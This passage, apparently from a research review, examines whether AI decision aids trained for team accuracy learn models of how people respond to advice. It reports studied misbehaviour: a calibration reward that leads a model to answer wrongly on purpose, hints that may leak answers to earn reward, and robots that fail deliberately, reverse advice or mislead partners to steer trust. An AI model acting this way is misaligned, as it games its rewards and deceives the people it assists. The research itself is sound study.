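The reward is 0.89 when *q* is 90%, 0.31 when it is 50% and −1.30 when it is 10%, so hints that would probably mislead people lose far more than good hints gain. The lower limit of −5 keeps a single extreme prediction from dominating. Training made sets with above-average rewards more likely and those below average less likely. It also applied small penalties for length and for drifting from the original model.

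The calculation of *q* uses the correct label, but the hint writer sees only the post. To earn a high reward, it has to infer who probably wrote the post and then word the hints so that people reach the same conclusion. This is close to the task in the argument, with *q* as the simulator's estimate of team accuracy on one case.

#### The test on people

For the final test, 693 people made 7,455 decisions on 678 new posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to hints from one of four writers, all based on Qwen 3.6 but trained in different ways:

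- HD-RL used the simulator fitted to human decisions.
- The second writer used the same method, but Qwen played the volunteers and supplied the 21,263 decisions.
- The third writer learned from pairs of hints in which Qwen had chosen the more useful one.
- The fourth writer gave hints followed by its own verdict, and earned its reward when the verdict was right.

The accuracy figures below are estimates that adjust for differences between people and between posts.

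| Training signal | Accuracy on human posts | Accuracy on AI posts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of human decisions (HD-RL) | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Simulator of Qwen's decisions | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen's choice of hints | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy of the writer's own verdict | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |

HD-RL's advantage of 8.6 to 12.7 points over the other writers is well supported, since it comes from random assignment and a fairly large sample. Its improvement over the 51.3% in the earlier data is less certain, because the earlier decisions came from different people looking at different posts, and the final test didn't include a group that saw the original hints or a group that saw none.

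The fourth writer's verdicts were 85.7% accurate in a separate test, far above anyone's accuracy with the hints. People would have done better by copying such a verdict, but Shu and colleagues withheld it to encourage people to examine the post themselves.

The hints can still suggest whether a person or an AI wrote a post. One AI-written post described someone as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint to look for "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" and a hint to look for informal, emotional language both point to those words, but the first suggests an AI author and the second a human one. In the earlier data, people correctly identified 65.3% of AI posts when the hints emphasized traits associated with AI, but only 37.3% when they emphasized traits associated with people. People seem to have followed the answer the hints implied about two times in three, though the posts in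 the two groups may have differed in other ways.

HD-RL's published examples fit this pattern. Its hints mention "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences" for AI posts, and "grammatical awkwardness" and "imperfect wording" for human posts. The other writers described emotional vulnerability and casual language in both kinds of post. Qwen had the same bias when choosing between hints, and even for AI posts, 83.6% of its choices emphasized human traits.

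Shu and colleagues criticize earlier systems for steering people toward a decision without helping them understand the evidence. But HD-RL's reward depends only on the predicted decision, so a hint that leaks the answer earns the same reward as one that clarifies the evidence. The researchers could test how much people rely on leaks by showing them the hints without the posts. If accuracy hardly fell, most of the gain would have come from leaked answers.

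The second writer, trained on Qwen's decisions, failed, which suggests that people's decisions contain information a language model doesn't supply when asked to imitate them. When Qwen played a volunteer, it identified 76.4% of the posts correctly, probably because it could already recognize AI writing. The decisions of a reader who can find the answer alone reveal little about which hints would help someone who can't. The missing information could still be very simple, perhaps just that most people can't recognize AI writing and tend to follow whatever the hints imply.

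Shu and colleagues released the trained model and the decisions. Their limitations section covers only the choice of a logarithmic reward, and they don't discuss misuse.

### Rewards with no reader

Designers can also train a language model to state its confidence accurately without simulating a reader. They score the stated confidence against whether the answer was right, using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. The logarithm in Band and colleagues' reward is one such rule, but they apply it to the simulated reader's belief instead of the model's stated confidence.

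Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their reward is

*o* − (*c* − *o*)².

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the language model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. On a set of questions that required combining facts from several passages, ordinary training for correctness left an average gap of 37 points between stated confidence and accuracy. The new reward cut the gap to 3 points and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On six other sets of questions, it cut the average gap from 46 points to 21.

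*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some ways of balancing the two parts of the reward encourage a language model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt is *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores zero, so it becomes the better choice on hard questions. When a small language model was trained for correctness alone, its accuracy on the hardest questions in one dataset was 21.0%, compared with 9.6% under the doubled penalty. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The single penalty avoids this in theory, and in that dataset it kept accuracy on the hardest questions at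 20.3%.

Other methods use the same principle. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward for stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score so designers can train on examples without reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the language model states while reasoning. None of these methods needs a response model, because the score depends only on the answer, the stated confidence and the truth.

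The drawback is that people may misread an accurate number. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues' reward is highest when the language model states 80%, whereas a reward based on the reader's belief is highest when the reader believes the chance is 80%. For the wary reader in Li and Steyvers's formula, who takes 80% to mean 59%, the second reward would favor stating 95%. The two rewards favor the same number only if the reader takes numbers at face value. For other readers, a response model would supply the adjustment.

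Turning numerical confidence into words requires some information about readers, even if calculating the number doesn't. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a list of hedges such as "probably" and has several language models rate how confident each one makes a statement sound. The list records each hedge's average rating and how much the ratings varied, since readers may disagree about what a phrase means. The system corrects the numerical confidence, looks up hedges that convey it, then has a language model rewrite the answer using them. The response model is the list, which anyone can read and which is separate from the language model that answered the question. But the list describes how language models interpret hedges, and people may interpret them differently.

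### What the systems learned about readers

The evidence is clearest for HD-RL's simulator, which predicted people's decisions on new posts and lost most of its advantage without the hints. The researchers divided the data by post rather than by person, so some volunteers probably contributed decisions to both training and testing. But the simulator had no information about who was answering, and hints trained with it also helped the new participants. It had learned how people in general respond to hints on this task. No one has shown whether it learned much beyond people's tendency to follow the verdict a hint implies.

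The other two simulated readers contain less evidence about people. LACIE's listener applied a rule from its prompt, and Band and colleagues' reader copied another language model. The tests with people show that these assumptions about readers were accurate enough to be useful when people had little other information, but not that either system discovered anything about human psychology.

It is harder to tell what the trained writers learned. LACIE's speaker connected signs of its own uncertainty to cautious wording, and HD-RL's writer connected signs of AI authorship to words like "balanced" and "smooth". Each could do this from a habit rewarded in training, without predicting a reader's reaction each time it writes. Such a habit would count as a response model only if the system could use it to predict people's decisions.

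Good writing is weak evidence of that ability. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) tested language models as listeners, judging whether a response suited its context, and as speakers, producing responses. Success as a listener generally didn't predict success as a speaker on the same item. Those models hadn't been trained against a simulated reader, but the result suggests the two skills can develop separately.

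Researchers could test whether HD-RL's writer models its readers by describing a different audience to it, such as professional editors who distrust hints. A writer that predicts readers' reactions should adapt its hints to the new audience, while one that only learned fixed habits would keep pointing out balanced phrases and awkward grammar. None of the three studies tested its trained writer this way.

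## Whether the reward requires a model of people

HD-RL's simulator shows that a system can learn how people respond to advice. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that an aid must learn this to score well on team accuracy. A small example helps test that claim.

### One person and one number

Someone has to choose between A and B, which are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. The person's own evidence makes A 40% likely, or odds of 2 to 3. The aid has independent evidence that makes A 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the two odds combines the evidence correctly and gives odds of 8 to 3, or a 73% chance of A.

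This person gives advice too little weight. Before multiplying, they raise the displayed odds to the power *w* = 0.5, which is the same as taking the square root. If the aid honestly displays 80%, they multiply their own odds by 2 instead of 4 and end up at 57%. To bring them to 73%, the aid has to display odds whose square root is 4, which means 16 to 1, or 94%. In general, the best display is

displayed odds = (aid's own odds)^(1/*w*).

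This is the 2022 curve for displayed confidence with α = 1/*w* and β = 0. Anyone who knew how the person combines odds could work out *w* from the display, because turning 80% into 94% is the best choice only for someone with *w* = 0.5. In that sense the aid contains a model of the person's response, but that model is a single number. The formula no longer includes the person's starting 40%, and it doesn't represent why they discount advice. If *w* is 1, the best display is the aid's actual confidence, 80%, so an aid trained only to be calibrated would do equally well without any information about people.

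Team accuracy requires even less than this. Bringing the person's belief to exactly 73% matters if the reward is a logarithmic score of that belief, like the one Band and colleagues used. Team accuracy depends only on the final choice, and someone who gives A a 57% chance already chooses it. The next table shows which displays lead people with *w* = 0.5 to the better choice when the aid's own estimate is 80%.

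| Person's starting chance of A | Chance of A with full weighting | Better choice | Displays that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | A | above 69% |
| 25% | 57% | A | above 90% |
| 15% | 41% | B | below 97% |
| 10% | 31% | B | below 98.8% |

An aid that met only the first kind of person would score the same whether it displayed 80% or 99%. The range narrows to 94% only when the aid uses one display for people with many different starting points, including some close to 20%, where the better choice changes from B to A. The aid has to fit *w* precisely because the cases vary in this way.

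An aid that can see the person's starting confidence and display any number doesn't need *w*. It can combine the odds itself, then display 99.99% when the person should choose A and 50% when they should stay with B. In this example, that works for anyone whose *w* is above about 0.15. It relies only on higher numbers moving people further. However, people who used such an aid repeatedly might stop believing it.

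### The good regulator theorem

A 1970 theorem in cybernetics seems to show that the reward requires a model of people. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. If an aid regulates people's decisions, the title implies that it must be a model of people.

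The theorem proves much less than its title claims. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism of the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The "model" also doesn't have to predict anything. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed response as a model, even though it could be the same for every state.

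By that standard, an aid that displayed 95% in every case could count as a model of its users. Such an aid can also do well, as the strong fixed marker did in Vodrahalli and colleagues' follow-up.

Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what counts as a model. They proved that whenever a system keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, an observer can interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the system updates consistently as new input arrives. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. For an aid with a fixed display, a single belief that never changes would be enough. Since the repaired theorem applies to every good regulator, it can't show whether a particular aid has learned about people.

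### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that uses a stricter definition of a model. In their environment, an agent's action in one state leads to other states with certain probabilities, and a model is an estimate of these transition probabilities. For a decision aid, a state might be what a doctor currently thinks about an X-ray, an action might be what the aid shows the doctor, and a transition probability might be the chance that the doctor then changes their answer.

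The agent receives a goal and has to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of success, on every goal up to that depth, is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem shows that such an agent's choices determine an estimate of each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

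√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.5, the depth is 51 and δ is zero, the error is at most 0.1. For an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.2. So even a fairly unreliable agent must contain accurate information about its environment if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a doctor changes their answer with an unknown probability each time the aid displays 90%. The aid has to display 90% on 25 occasions, all starting from the same state. Before it begins, it commits to either the doctor changing their answer at most *k* times or the doctor changing it more than *k* times. A competent aid commits to the likelier outcome, so it chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is low and "at most *k*" when *k* is high. If its choice changes when *k* is around 12 or 13, the doctor must change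 their answer about half the time. Each occasion takes two steps and the commitment takes one, so this goal has a depth of 51.

A single bet would show only whether the probability is above or below some threshold, but asking about many values of *k* locates the probability. Similarly, each starting point in the odds example rules out some displays, and together the starting points determine *w*.

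Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The method still worked, with an average error at depth 50 of 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. However, the researchers had built a world model into the agents and hidden it from the recovery method. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behavior, but not that an agent trained only on rewards will acquire one.

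*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some evidence that agents can learn a model of their environment by training for reward. The researchers trained agents to move a simulated jointed arm to target positions, without giving them a model of how the arm moves. They then extracted a model from the agents' estimates of future reward. Plans based on this model were close to optimal even for reaching a target velocity, which the agents had never trained on. In another test with only four training goals, agents that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. A few goals can evidently be enough to learn an accurate model when they all depend on the same physics.

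### People as the environment

Several of the theorem's assumptions don't hold for people. The transition probabilities must stay fixed, but over 50 rounds Li and Steyvers's participants became much less willing to accept an overconfident AI's wrong answers. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, but a doctor who has discovered that an aid exaggerates can't easily forget it. Finally, the agent must observe the true state, but an aid can't observe people's beliefs, only their answers and clicks.

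Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last of these assumptions and the assumption that the agent never acts at random, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. For the same probability of 0.5 and depth of 51, the largest possible error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18, even with a failure rate of zero. The failure rate also has to be below one half, because an agent that settled every bet by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing. In a separate result, Cifuentes showed that an agent that doesn't act at random needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

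The extension to hidden states covers goals that refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, its best policy wouldn't depend on those probabilities. Team accuracy depends on a recorded decision, which the designers can observe. It doesn't directly measure what the person believed or why, so this theorem gives no reason to expect the AI to have a model of the beliefs behind the decision.

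A more serious problem is that the theorem needs many goals with many steps, while the systems in the earlier sections had one goal and their training scored one predicted response at a time. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about agents that pursue only immediate goals, which the very next state must satisfy. Even a perfect agent of this kind needs to know only which action is best, so its choices don't narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability. For example, if every display has the same effect on the doctor, any display is a best choice, so the aid's choice is compatible with a doctor who always changes their answer and with one who never does.

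In the odds example, an aid that acted once did reveal *w*, because the example assumed a formula, with one unknown number, linking the person's responses to all possible displays. The theorem instead allows the response to 80% to be unrelated to the response to 90%. Real people fall somewhere between these two cases. Their responses to nearby numbers are surely related, so a well-fitted display reveals something about them, but how much depends on assumptions about people that the theorem doesn't supply.

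Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a way to calculate what an aid that acts once does need to know. Suppose it chooses between two displays with success rates *u*₁ and *u*₂, where *u*₁ is higher, and picks the worse one with probability *x*. As a fraction of the best possible success rate, it loses

*x*·(*u*₁ − *u*₂)/*u*₁.

In the X-ray example, displaying 95% led to a correct decision 74% of the time, and displaying 80% did so 38% of the time. An aid that came within 5% of the best score could therefore choose the worse display at most about 10% of the time. It must have some way to identify the better display when the difference is this large, but it doesn't need to estimate either success rate. When two displays work almost equally well, it hardly needs to distinguish them.

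Nayebi's theorems require good performance only on average, which suits a reward for team accuracy better than requiring it on every goal would. They also allow random choices and hidden states. No theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test, so Nayebi concludes that "necessity is task-relative". *World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises a related concern about methods that fit one global model without identifying which parts of it the agent's behavior constrains.

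### One reward under many conditions

A single goal can still require a detailed model if the agent has to pursue it under enough different conditions. Richens and Everitt proved this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) for an agent that learns what has changed in its environment and must then choose well without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To assess risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

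If an agent does nearly as well as possible under every change of a certain kind, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the outcome. The proof mixes changes in varying proportions and finds the points where the best decision switches. These points determine the probabilities, much as the switch between bets does in the later theorem. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible performance, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

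This result supports the argument better than the result about many goals, because an aid deployed across hospitals has one objective and many conditions. Doctors may be tired, new to the job or used to frequent false alarms. An aid that advised all of them well would need information about how these conditions change the way doctors use advice.

The theorem's requirements are extreme, however. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which for an aid could include a doctor's trust and attention. Ordinary training data covers only the conditions that happened to occur. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but not a full model. Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, as when a program classifies an image, but an aid's display matters because it affects someone.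 Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, so this assumption no longer prevents the result from applying to aids.

In practice, nobody tells the aid what kind of person it is advising. Suppose it serves some people with *w* = 0.5 and others with *w* = 1. If someone in the second group starts at 40% and sees the 94% display, they end up at 91% instead of 73%. This mistake lowers the logarithmic score nearly three times as much as showing an honest 80% to someone in the first group. To do well with both groups, the aid has to tell them apart, perhaps from their earlier decisions.

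Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a general version of this. If two hidden settings call for incompatible actions at the same point, an agent that does well enough in both must have different information in its memory when it gets there. Otherwise it would act the same way in both settings and do worse in at least one. For example, if the wrong display reduces accuracy by 10 points, an aid that can't tell two kinds of people apart must lose at least 5 points with at least one kind.

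The aid can ignore differences between people that don't change its best action. One doctor might discount advice because an earlier aid made a terrible mistake, and another because they are proud of their own judgment. If the same display works best for both, the aid earns no extra reward for telling them apart. But the reason for a doctor's distrust might matter a great deal if the aid were trying to deceive them about something else.

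### How much of the argument this supports

The theory supports the weakest of the three conclusions, that the aid contains some model of how people respond, but only where people's errors in judging advice change which display is best. In those cases, an aid that scores close to the best possible must contain enough information to choose between displays that work very differently. An aid whose score is good but not close to the best may need only the rule that people follow high numbers.

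Whether we can conclude that the model can be retargeted depends on how the aid was trained. If an aid met the conditions of Richens and colleagues' first theorem, its policy would contain enough information to work out how people respond to each display in each state, and this information could serve any goal in the same environment. Training on single decisions guarantees only a ranking of displays by how well they lead to correct answers. That ranking might also help someone who wanted to produce false beliefs, but the theorems don't show that it would be enough.

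None of these results implies that training for team accuracy on one task produces a general model of how readily people believe what they are told. The theorems would require such a model only if the training tested people's responses to many kinds of claims in many situations. An assistant trained to teach, negotiate and give advice over long conversations would come closer to meeting that condition than one trained to help people read X-rays.

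All of these theorems use an agent's behavior to establish a minimum for what it knows. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes about the causal result, the theorem doesn't show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does. An agent may also know more than its behavior reveals. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned an accurate model but plans badly, so examining its internal activity could uncover knowledge that their method would miss. This possibility matters most for aids built on language models, which learn a lot about people from text before anyone rewards them for team accuracy.

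## Repeated use, where trust itself can be changed

The training methods described so far scored one decision at a time. But a doctor may consult the same aid for months, and what it shows in one case affects how the doctor interprets it later.

Suppose a doctor follows an aid half the time. On today's X-ray the aid is 10 points more likely to be right than the doctor, and on tomorrow's it is 60 points more likely. An inflated display today would raise the doctor's chance of following the aid from 50% to 90%, which adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the expected number of correct decisions. If the doctor then notices the exaggeration and follows the aid only 40% of the time tomorrow, the team loses 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 expected correct decisions. The inflated display therefore lowers the two-day total by 0.02, so a reward based on that total would favor the accurate display, even though a reward for single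 decisions would favor the inflated one.

In this example, an aid trained to improve later decisions as well as the current one does better by being honest. But that training also rewards managing trust, which means choosing what to show partly for its effect on later decisions, and honest displays aren't always the best way to manage trust.

### Trust as a hidden state

Researchers often describe this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. As in the world-model theorems, each action changes the state with certain probabilities, but the system also earns a reward at each step and can't observe the whole state. The hidden part is the person's trust, which the system has to estimate from their behavior. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward. The reward doesn't have to include trust, because trust affects the total through later decisions. People's responses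 can change over time in this framework, as long as the rules for how trust changes stay fixed.

Researchers can learn those rules from data. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) had 245 people judge whether each of 20 strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI recommended an answer each time and was right on 15 of the 20. Participants learned the right answer after each decision. The researchers' model predicts a person's initial trust, how trust changes after each outcome, and whether the person accepts the next recommendation. A version with three levels of trust fitted the data best. The model predicted reliance more accurately than several alternatives, including one in which people weigh the possible gains and losses from following the AI. The results also suggest that trust is more stable when the stakes are higher.

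In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used a model of this kind to control a robot arm. The robot and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or move the object themselves. The team earns 1 point for each bottle the robot clears, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass, and earns nothing for an object the person moves. The researchers fitted the trust model to data from 222 people, then computed the policy with the highest expected total score.

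Under this policy the robot began with the bottles, which people would let it move even if they distrusted it, and left the glass until last. A comparison robot that ignored trust in its planning started with the glass. The researchers tested both robots on 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real arm, and the robot succeeded every time it tried to move something. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher in both tests, and their human members stepped in to move the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the lab.

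Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots, so the benefit may have come mostly from attempting the glass when trust was already high. The robot also managed trust honestly, since it could lift the glass and its success with the bottles was fair evidence of that. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) reports that a robot planning over several interactions improved both team performance and trust.

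### When lower trust pays

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose with any object. They cut the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3 points. The best policy started with the can to find out whether the person would step in. If the person did nothing, the robot inferred that trust was too high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. This policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximized trust.

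The deliberate failures gave people false evidence about the arm's ability to handle bottles so that they would have a more accurate view of its ability to handle the glass. The arm could not speak, but an aid that could display a warning could achieve the same thing honestly.

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), low trust was useful even to a robot with accurate sensors. A simulated person and robot search 15 sites. At each one, the robot scans for threats and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which is slow to put on. Combining injuries and lost time gives these costs per site:

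| | Person wears gear | Person doesn't wear gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The robot and the person have the same objective, the lowest total cost. Trust is α/(α + β), where α grows by 10 each time the advice turns out right and β grows by 20 each time it turns out wrong. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about the rest of the time: that the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends, and that the person ignores the robot and relies on an earlier report about the site.

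The assumption determines whether honest advice is the best policy. Suppose trust is 0.3, and a person who ignores the robot would choose the better action 60% of the time. The chance that the person takes the better action is then:

| | Honest advice | Reversed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful people do the opposite | 30% | 70% |
| Distrustful people ignore the advice | 72% | 42% |

If trust is *t*, honest advice to someone who does the opposite of advice they distrust works with probability *t*, and reversed advice works with probability 1 − *t*. Reversed advice is therefore better whenever trust is below one half, and it works more often as trust falls. Wrong advice lowers trust more than right advice raises it, so the robot can reach very low trust faster than very high trust. For someone who ignores advice they distrust, honest advice is more likely to work than reversed advice by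 exactly *t*, so the robot gains nothing by lowering trust.

Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions under each set of conditions. The results below are for an accurate sensor and a starting trust of 0.33. In some missions, the robot earned a bonus for gaining trust when its advice turned out right. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. The mean reward in the table excludes this bonus.

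| What the robot assumes distrustful people do | What they really do | Bonus for gaining trust | Mean team reward | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | No | −768 | 0.22 |
| The opposite | The opposite | Yes | −833 | 0.35 |
| The opposite | Ignore the advice | No | −809 | 0.22 |
| Ignore the advice | Ignore the advice | No | −711 | 0.48 |

With the team reward alone, the robot gave reversed advice and lowered trust from 0.33 to 0.22. With the bonus, it gave honest advice in most situations but scored 65 fewer points. It still went back to reversed advice near the last site, where there was little trust left to gain. When trust started at 0.67, the robot scored only 3 fewer points with the bonus.

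No people took part in this study. The researchers cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on one another, but that doesn't show that people do the opposite of what a distrusted machine recommends. If people instead ignore such advice, the manipulative robot scores 98 points lower than one that assumes they ignore it. The simulation shows that a shared goal doesn't guarantee honest advice, but whether the incentive to manipulate exists in practice depends on how people respond to advice they distrust.

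A follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), lets designers limit what a trust bonus costs the team. They choose a function Φ that rises with trust, and after each site the robot receives

γ·Φ(new trust) − Φ(old trust),

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Over *N* sites, with each payment discounted, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γ^*N*·Φ(final trust) − Φ(initial trust). Every policy starts from the same trust, so the bonus can change the robot's choices only through the final trust. If designers keep the possible final values of Φ within ε/γ^*N* of one another, the team loses at most ε. In the simulation, raising ε from 0 to 300 led the robot to give honest advice in most situations. This was still a simulation of people who do the opposite when they distrust the robot, and the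 limit on the cost says nothing about how much trust the bonus will gain.

### Influence on real partners

A robot whose goal differs from the person's has a more obvious reason to mislead. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which a robot and a person both want plates on a table, but each would rather the other carried them. If the person knows that carrying is easy for the robot, the robot brings two plates on each of two trips. If the person has to infer how hard carrying is for the robot from its actions, the robot can bring one plate and stop. A trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, the person's falls from 4 to 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. In one version of the example, a person who realizes the robot might be misleading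 them isn't fooled.

Losey and Sadigh tested a similar trick on 10 volunteers, who worked with a virtual robot to keep a simulated pendulum upright. The robot also had the goal of making the person do more of the work. When it deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start, people put in more effort, but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. People's agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, yet they felt they understood the robot about as well as before. Because the researchers wrote the unbalancing strategy by hand, based on their model of trusting people, the test shows that such a strategy can mislead people, but not that training would produce it.

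Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn ways to influence people through training. They used a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players collect ingredients, cook soup, plate it and deliver it. The agent learned from recordings of people playing with each other and never practiced on people.

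In one experiment, the recordings came from 20 ordinary games and 5 games in which one player also had to move ingredients onto counters. The agent then had to play for a different reward, which doubled when its human partner delivered the soup. It learned to leave a plate on the counter near the partner. In one game the partner responded by dropping an onion and serving the soup. The researchers found that nobody in the recordings had used this strategy, though some players had put plates down and others had picked up plates near them. The training method estimates how much future reward each action leads to. A partner holding a plate was valuable under the new reward, so the method also assigned value to actions that made this likely, including leaving a plate within reach.

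Ten people played with this agent and several others, for 30 games with each agent in each kitchen. This agent earned more than agents that imitated the recordings, and more than one trained by playing with other AI agents in a simulator.

In a separate experiment with the same 10 people, soups made only of tomatoes earned a bonus. This time the researchers recorded games in which only one player knew about the bonus, which encouraged that player to try to influence the other. They also gave the agent a component that condensed its recent experience into a few numbers describing the partner's current strategy. The component learned to do this by predicting what would happen next in the game. The agent learned to block the way to the onions until the partner turned toward the tomatoes, and then return to its own work. It scored higher than an agent with the same history but no such component.

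To test whether the agent was just better at cooking, Hong and colleagues paired all the agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and couldn't be influenced. The agents scored about the same, so the advantage with real partners probably came from changing what those partners did. This check covers the blocking strategy but not the plates.

The plate experiment supports the third step of the argument, that rewarding an agent for the team's results favors learning how people respond. The designers gave the agent neither a theory of human behavior nor a separate response model, yet its estimates of future reward came to reflect how people respond to a nearby plate. But this pattern is simple, and it has more to do with what is convenient for people than with what they believe. We also can't tell from ten users in a small game how often such strategies would appear in advice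 about X-rays or loans.

### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

The agents in the cooking game changed what was within reach, but an assistant can also change what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proved that interfering with a person's observations can help even when the assistant and the person have exactly the same goal. An action interferes with observations if it gives the person less information than another action with otherwise the same effects. The researchers found three reasons for an assistant to do this.

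One reason is to communicate something only the assistant knows. Suppose someone has to choose which version of a program to install, and only the assistant knows which versions work with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, its best option is to hide the incompatible versions from the list. This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can tell the person everything it knows with no drawbacks. In practice, messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so Emmons and colleagues expect this incentive to matter even for assistants that can send text.

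An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In the paper's example, someone chooses between two computers built around ordinary processors. The assistant disguises one as a machine with a graphics processor and sees which one the person picks. It can then use what it learns to make later choices for the person. This case depends most directly on repeated use, because the person may get the wrong computer today in exchange for better choices later. The incentive disappears if the person and the assistant can exchange information freely. It would also disappear if the person used today's choice as a code for their wider preferences, but people are unlikely to do that.

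The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two options is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual reveals the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which option is better, so the person expects that option to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. With a difference of *d*, one version of their rule makes the chance of a correct choice 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). The results are:

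| | Correct choices | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 87% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 98% | 3.93 |

With the manual, people choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the better option is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The summary makes every choice look moderately important. Since neither side has private information here, better communication doesn't remove this reason to favor the summary, which disappears only if people reliably choose the better option. A reward for team accuracy would favor the summary more strongly than a reward for value, because it counts low-stakes mistakes as heavily as high-stakes ones.

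Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Someone who knows that the assistant hides incompatible programs learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. But few users know an aid's policy in that much detail, and a person who took the disguised computer at face value would be wrong about it.

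### Agreeing with people to keep their trust

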